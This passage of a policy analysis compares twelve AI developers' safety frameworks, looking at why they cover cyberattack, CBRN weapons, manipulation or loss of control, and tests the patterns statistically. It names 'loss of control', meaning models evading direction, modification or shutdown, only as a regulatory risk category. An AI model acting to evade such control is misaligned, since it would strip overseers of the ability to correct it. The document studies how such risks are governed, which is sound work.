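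Anthropic had the same models, customers and founders throughout, so none of these can explain the differences. Only the document written for regulators covers manipulation and radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said its proposal covers four risks because they could cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, and because frontier AI could plausibly enable them in the near term. This implies that it didn't think manipulation met that standard.

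Anthropic wrote the proposal mainly for the US federal government and may have left out risks that would be politically difficult to regulate, so the proposal isn't purely a statement of what the company believes. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattack, even though the company tests its own models heavily for that risk and wants governments to require such tests. A gap in the policy therefore doesn't always mean that Anthropic considers the risk minor.

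When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattack, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. Its summary of the same framework, updated in July 2026, adds harmful manipulation. The EU Code is the more likely source of the addition, because it covers manipulation and SB 53 doesn't.

### Where OpenAI got its wording

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to serve as both the published framework that SB 53 requires and a public summary of the fuller document that OpenAI prepares under the EU Code.

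OpenAI took much of the new framework's list from the legal texts. Its definition of cyber offence closely follows the EU's and uses the same four examples: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. For loss of control, OpenAI starts with the EU's wording about being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. It then adds murder, assault, extortion and theft from California's SB 53, which treats those crimes separately from evading control.

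OpenAI also adopted roughly California's threshold for severe harm, which is far lower than the one in its Preparedness Framework.

The limits beneath these headings changed less. In the CBRN section, the middle tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's "High" limit for biology and chemistry nearly word for word, and the top tier repeats its "Critical" limit. Neither tier mentions radiological or nuclear weapons, although the heading does.

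OpenAI published three tiers for loss of control, but it calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, a risk it already tracked. It published no tiers for manipulation. The Code, as METR quotes it, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI may have set tiers for manipulation in the unpublished version. If it hasn't, it has named the risk without meeting one of the Code's main requirements.

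OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document and helps decide which are necessary. This is sensible for a compliance document, but it makes a new domain there weaker evidence of a change in OpenAI's view of the danger than a new domain in the Preparedness Framework would be.

### Templates from METR and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also end up with similar lists because they consult the same people and start from the same documents. METR, the most important example, took part in drafting the EU Code and offers to help developers that are considering a framework of their own.

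In August 2025 METR published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which any company can copy without permission. It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's survey of existing frameworks. In November METR added material from SB 53 and marked which passages came from which law. Both versions list the Code's four risks as ones the company always assesses. METR let developers change the risk tiers, and wrote in November that the example did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements".

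A company that used METR's template would adopt the EU's list even if no law required it to. The template leaves out the four cyberattack examples that OpenAI repeats from the Code, so OpenAI probably used the Code directly, though it credits METR with first proposing the kind of policy its approach draws on.

The Frontier Model Forum has a similar role inside the industry, and OpenAI names it as a source of feedback when assessing risks. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. This gives the consensus among the Forum's members some legal weight, and it means that copying other companies can be part of complying with the law.

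Companies also influenced lawmakers. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting wasn't consistent enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. When a company's list matches the law on weapons or cyberattack, lawmakers may have adopted what companies were already doing.

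### Telling compulsion, imitation and shared judgement apart

Compulsion, imitation and shared expert judgement can all produce the same list, but they should leave different evidence behind.

| Explanation | What would support it | The closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Only companies under a legal duty make the change, close to a deadline and in the law's terms | xAI adding manipulation |
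| Imitation | A company with no legal duty adopts another's wording or unusual choices | OpenAI drawing on Meta's criteria in 2025 |
| Shared judgement | Companies respond to the same evidence, give their own reasons and test accordingly | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta giving nuclear weapons less emphasis |

Both legal lists include nuclear weapons, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set no limits for them in their own policies. On this risk, the companies seem to have followed their own judgement despite the law.

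Other cases fit all three explanations. SB 53 excludes information that people could get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). Three months after the law took effect, Meta similarly changed its "net new" criterion so that it no longer compares its models with other general-purpose AI. Meta may have been following the law, but it may equally have copied OpenAI's criterion or noticed the flaw in its old one independently.

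Drafts and internal records would help most. If Meta's staff had proposed the new comparison before SB 53 existed, the law couldn't be the reason. Without such records, a change in the law would be the best test. If the EU removed manipulation from the Code, and OpenAI and xAI then dropped it while Google kept it, that would suggest that OpenAI and xAI had covered it mainly because of the law, and Google mainly because of its own judgement.

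The New York and Illinois laws will provide a weaker test when they take effect in 2027 and 2028. They cover the same risks as SB 53, so even if laws do shape the lists, these two shouldn't lead companies to add new domains. The Illinois law could still affect how closely companies follow their frameworks, because it will require an independent audit of whether each large developer followed the required procedures, though not of whether its models are safe.

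### Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere

Manipulation is the best test of the legal explanation, because the EU Code covers it and SB 53 doesn't. Meta, a large American company, has to follow California's definition but has refused to sign the Code. In April 2026 it added loss of control, which is on both lists, and left out manipulation. This fits the legal explanation quite well.

Meta is still subject to the EU Act, though, and may have to persuade regulators that it manages manipulation in some other way. The laws could explain why Meta added loss of control, but it had already left out manipulation in February 2025, when neither law applied.

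NVIDIA hasn't signed the Code either, but it listed persuasion and manipulation in 2025, so a developer can cover that risk without signing. Its list also includes CBRN weapons and cyberattack. Loss of control is the only risk on both legal lists that it omits. NVIDIA earns far more than $500 million a year, so SB 53 would require it to have a framework if it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. If NVIDIA crosses that threshold and law shapes coverage, its next framework should include loss of control.

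Cohere signed the whole Code, but its public framework doesn't mention CBRN weapons, loss of control or manipulation. These omissions aren't clear evidence against the legal explanation, because Cohere's signature doesn't show that it had to assess all four risks. The safety chapter matters only for the most advanced models, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that has no such models and doesn't plan any may still sign the chapter voluntarily.

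Cohere wrote its different list in February 2025, before the strictest duties existed for any company, so being exempt from them can't explain why it chose those risks. It is plausible that Cohere kept the list because those duties didn't apply to it. G42, Magic and Naver hadn't signed the Code either, and all three named catastrophic risks. Most companies outside the law's reach chose a fairly ordinary list, though they were free to keep an unusual one.

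Cohere's expansion could provide a clearer test. With the money it was trying to raise in October 2026, it could train much larger models. If one of them crosses the EU threshold, the Code will require Cohere to assess weapons, loss of control and manipulation, regardless of what it thinks of the evidence. Cohere might report the change only in a document for the AI Office, unless it also crosses California's compute and revenue thresholds and has to publish a framework there.

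### How business models can work through law

Someone defending the business explanation can reply that a company's business still matters even when laws shape the list, because its size, the countries where it sells and how it releases its models all affect which rules apply to it.

Under California's SB 53, whether a developer must publish a framework depends partly on its revenue, including its parent company's. Suppose two developers train identical models with more than 10^26 operations, and each earns $300 million a year. One is independent, and the other belongs to a retailer with billions in revenue. SB 53 requires a published framework only from the retailer's subsidiary, although the models are equally dangerous. Similarly, a developer that keeps its models out of the EU avoids the EU's duties but loses European customers.

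Both SB 53 and the EU Code require developers to protect a model's unreleased weights, which is less of a burden for an open-weight developer once it has published them. The Code also lists release strategy and number of users as possible sources of systemic risk, so a company with an unusual business can get a different assessment under the Code even though it starts from the same four risks.

This reply is right about who has to publish a framework, but it doesn't support the predictions about what goes in it. The legal thresholds depend on revenue, computing power and location, not on whether a company sells to employers, runs a chatbot or earns its money from advertising. Every covered company faces the same list of four risks in the EU and the same list of three in California. The law should therefore make Amazon's list more like xAI's, whereas the business explanation predicts that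 they will differ.

Commercial interests may matter more for how precise a framework is. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to name the required risks but avoid exact limits. OpenAI's manipulation section, which has no tiers, and xAI's removal of its numerical limits in June 2026 are both consistent with this. But xAI kept those limits in its December 2025 version, which it wrote specifically for SB 53, so the threat of a fine can't fully explain why it dropped them six months later.

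## What does a comparison of all twelve developers show?

Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey named at least one autonomy domain. The four developers whose frameworks didn't, Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA, had all published the weights of their main models, while the other eight mostly kept theirs closed. This is the best evidence from the whole group that a business model shapes coverage, but with so few companies, reclassifying one or two changes the result a great deal.

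### How often would chance produce this split?

There are 495 ways to label four of the twelve companies "open weights", and only one selects exactly Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. If release practice had nothing to do with the lists, the probability (p) of a perfect match by chance would therefore be 1 in 495, or about 0.002.

This is Fisher's exact test. It is exact because it counts every possible arrangement, so it works even with a dozen cases. The one-sided version counts only the arrangements in which open-weight developers leave out autonomy domains at least as often as they did. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce a pattern this strong. It doesn't give the probability that the pattern is a coincidence, which also depends on how plausible the link was beforehand.

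### Which developers were open?

The result depends on correctly sorting the companies by whether their models are open or closed. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, published an index of their openness on 1 December 2025, eight days before METR posted its survey. The index rates GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Heavy as closed, Meta's Llama 4 as open, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models as highly open. *Open-Source Speed Demon* records that NVIDIA released another Nemotron model, Nemotron 3 Nano, that same month. This evidence settles the classification of six of the twelve developers.

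Four of the others are fairly easy to classify. G42 had published its Jais models, Amazon and Naver kept their main models closed, and Magic had released no open-weight models. Microsoft is harder to classify because it mostly sold OpenAI's closed models but published the weights of its own small Phi models.

Cohere is the hardest developer to classify. Anyone could download its Command A model, but the licence barred commercial use. Artificial Analysis, which scores access and licensing separately, gives downloadable weights the top score for access but gives a ban on commercial use zero for licensing, the same as closed weights. Access matters more than the licence for misuse, but less for revenue.

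| How the companies are sorted | Deals at least as lopsided | p |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA are open | 1 in 495 | 0.002 |
| Microsoft is open too, because of Phi | 8 in 792 | 0.010 |
| Cohere is closed, because of its licence | 4 in 220 | 0.018 |
| Cohere is closed and xAI is open, because xAI published an older model | 33 in 495 | 0.067 |
| Any company that has published any weights is open | 70 in 495 | 0.14 |

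The totals in the middle column differ because the number of open developers differs. If Cohere is classed as closed, for example, only three developers are open. There are 220 ways to choose three of the twelve developers, and in four of them none of the three has an autonomy domain.

If xAI then replaces Cohere in the open group, the match is no longer perfect. The test must count the 32 assignments in which three of the four open developers lack an autonomy domain, as well as the one perfect assignment, which makes p more than 30 times larger than in the first row. Classing xAI as open is hard to defend, since its current models were closed, but Cohere could reasonably be classed as open or closed.

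The last row uses the loosest rule, which counts every company that had published some weights. At least eight had, including OpenAI and Google. Under that rule, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in seven.

### What counts as an autonomy domain?

The other half of the classification, whether a framework covers autonomy risks, is just as uncertain. METR records automated AI research as only an "enabling" capability in Meta's framework. If that counts as naming the risk, p rises to 0.018. NVIDIA let a model's level of autonomy affect its risk category, and counting both Meta and NVIDIA as covering autonomy raises p to 0.091. G42 described its two domains as "an initial list", so it may not have rejected the autonomy domains.

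The category "autonomy domains" also covers different dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon qualified only because they named automated AI research or self-improvement. Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI would also meet a narrower definition that required companies to name a risk of AI escaping or undermining human control. Microsoft had a domain called "advanced autonomy", but the limits METR quotes concern long tasks and automated research.

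Under the narrower definition, the four open-weight developers still have no loss-of-control domain, but neither do several closed ones. The p-value is 0.071 if Microsoft counts as naming the risk and 0.14 if it doesn't. Much of the original split therefore reflects whether frameworks cover automated AI research, and the evidence that open-weight developers avoid naming loss of control in particular is much weaker.

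### The pattern came before the hypothesis

Nobody appears to have predicted this split before METR's table existed. Someone who compares enough company traits with enough risk domains will eventually find a neat match. Twenty independent comparisons, each with a 1 in 495 chance of a perfect split, would have about a 4% chance of producing at least one. If each had a probability of 0.018, as when Cohere is counted as closed, the chance would be about 31%.

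Business models also can't fully explain the split, because customers and exposure to misuse give companies of every type little reason to name autonomy domains. Those factors can explain why four companies left the domains out, but not why eight included them.

Fear of a blocked release would affect open-weight developers differently from others, because they have fewer ways to release a restricted model. But METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment in the frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA, so naming another risk domain would probably not have stopped either company from releasing a model. This fear therefore poorly explains two of the four omissions.

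Harmful manipulation provides a fairer test, because the prediction that open-weight developers should name it more often is based on how open release works, not on the table. One of the four open-weight developers named it (NVIDIA), as did one of the eight others (Google DeepMind). If the two developers that named it were drawn at random from the twelve, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur more than half the time (p about 0.58).

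The card-dealing comparison also assumes that each company decided independently. But OpenAI used Meta's framework when it wrote its own criteria, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. Copying reduces the independent evidence. If the eight companies that named an autonomy domain made only four separate decisions between them, the probability of a perfect split would be 1 in 70, or 0.014.

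The split is no longer perfect. Meta added loss of control in 2026 and later returned to publishing weights. Amazon published the weights of Ergo when its list already included automated AI research. If nothing relevant has changed at the other ten companies, p is now about 0.045. New laws have also made several lists more similar, so it is harder to isolate the role of release practice in a later snapshot.

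### Business customers, Forum membership and capability

The three companies that mainly sell AI to businesses were as likely as the other nine to name an autonomy domain. Two of the three did (Amazon and Microsoft, but not Cohere), as did six of the other nine.

The business explanation makes a more specific prediction about harms to customers. Cohere and NVIDIA were the only companies to name discrimination. Whether this supports the explanation depends on which companies count as selling to businesses:

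- With only Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft in the group, one of three named discrimination, compared with one of the other nine (p about 0.45).
- Adding NVIDIA makes it two of four, compared with none of the other eight (p about 0.09).
- Adding G42 as well, since it sells to governments and companies, makes it two of five (p about 0.15).

The second grouping gives the explanation some support, but Amazon and Microsoft are still exceptions.

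Membership of the Frontier Model Forum might explain coverage if companies learn from one another there. Five of its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta) named an autonomy domain, compared with three of the six other companies. That difference is in the expected direction, but 252 of the 924 ways to choose six of the twelve companies would produce one at least as large in that direction (p about 0.27).

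Forum membership doesn't account for the open-weight split either. Among the six members, Meta was the only open-weight developer and the only one without an autonomy domain, a match that would occur by chance one time in six. Among the six non-members, the three open-weight developers were also the three without an autonomy domain, which would occur by chance one time in 20. The probability of both matches occurring by chance is 1 in 120, or 0.008.

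Capability can be checked in a similar way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had leading models, and all three named an autonomy domain, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Among the other nine developers, open-weight status still perfectly separates those that named an autonomy domain from those that didn't, which would happen by chance 1 time in 126.

Open release therefore predicts the autonomy gap better than these other traits, if Cohere counts as open and Meta and NVIDIA count as leaving autonomy out. But twelve companies are too few to separate the effects of many overlapping traits. Dividing them by release practice and Forum membership already leaves Meta alone in one group, so anything else unusual about Meta could explain its list of risks equally well.

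### What larger scorecards can add

Three published comparisons use far more detailed evidence than a table of domains, but they mostly measure how good a framework is or how a company behaves, so they can test the business explanation only indirectly.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The team gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "may consider", and scored only the commitments in each framework, not whether the company kept them.

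Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%. The overall score is a poor guide to how many risks a company names, because the criterion for how well a company covers known risks makes up only 5% of the total. G42 scored 24% and Meta 21% while naming two risk domains each, and Google DeepMind scored 20% while naming five.

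The coverage criterion alone seems to support the open-weight pattern, though not as fully independent evidence. Meta, G42, NVIDIA and Cohere averaged 21% on it, against 47% for the other eight. The researchers read the same frameworks as METR and gave credit for some of the same autonomy risks, so their scores and METR's reading partly reflect the same gap. Amazon, Microsoft and Naver each named an autonomy domain but still got 25%, the same as Meta, G42 and NVIDIA.

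Rankings also depend on what the graders read. Stelling and colleagues note that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute the difference between the scorecards to their focus on written commitments, since other scorecards also consider research and reports on particular models.

The August 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is more useful for judging Forum membership. Two researchers independently scored every company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on eight promises, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. All six Forum members scored at least 60% and averaged 74%, while the ten other companies averaged 41%.

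This gap is much clearer than the one in coverage, but it has several possible causes. The Forum members were among the first to sign the commitments, so they had longer to publish evidence. Inflection AI, which isn't a member, signed at the same time and scored only 37%. This suggests that signing early isn't enough, though it is a single case. The study also awarded one of its 30 points, for sharing information about risks, largely on the basis of Forum membership. That favors members slightly, but one point can't explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

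One of the 30 questions comes close to measuring coverage. To meet its standard, a company's attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour had to cover every area in the White House text, including biological and cyber risks, self-replication and bias. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. Yet neither had autonomous replication as a full domain in METR's survey a year later, so even the companies with the broadest testing didn't make everything they tested for a full domain.

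The White House study also criticises governments for asking companies with different business models to make identical promises. It recommends fitting commitments to each company's role, because a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models. The same reasoning could justify some differences between safety frameworks, but it is harder to apply to the autonomy domains, since all twelve companies in METR's survey develop models.

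The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute can show whether a company's wider conduct changed along with its business. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June and survey answers from the five companies that replied. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

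Meta's rise in the ranking gives the business explanation little support, although it followed the release of a closed model and a longer framework. Meta's grade rose only from D to D+, and it climbed partly because xAI fell to an F. Reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but criticised it for leaving out tests of manipulation. The Index lists Meta's provisions on loss of control among several companies' constructive attempts to manage extreme risks, but panelists judged those attempts "entirely inadequate". These comments concern the framework and the tests, and don't show whether closing the model changed either.

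Reviewers marked xAI down partly because it had published no tests of automated AI research, and partly because Grok had produced sexualised images. xAI added harmful manipulation to its framework four weeks after the Index stopped collecting evidence, so its lower rank doesn't reflect that addition. A better list of risks might have improved xAI's grade for safety frameworks, but that is only one of six areas in the Index.

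The Index is also of little use as a test across companies. Only five of its nine companies had published a framework, and of the four developers without an autonomy domain in December 2025, it covers only Meta. It isn't fully independent confirmation of Stelling and colleagues' results either, because its framework criteria and some of its evidence came from SaferAI.

One reviewer complained of "no discussion of how risks are chosen", a criticism that applies to the evidence behind all three scorecards. Scores based on public documents can't show whether a company considered a domain and rejected it or never discussed it. Earlier drafts of the frameworks would help, especially if they showed that Meta, G42, Cohere or NVIDIA had considered an autonomy domain and recorded why they removed it. Even one draft in which a company gave a planned open-weight release as the reason would be better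 evidence of a causal link than the 1 in 495 result.
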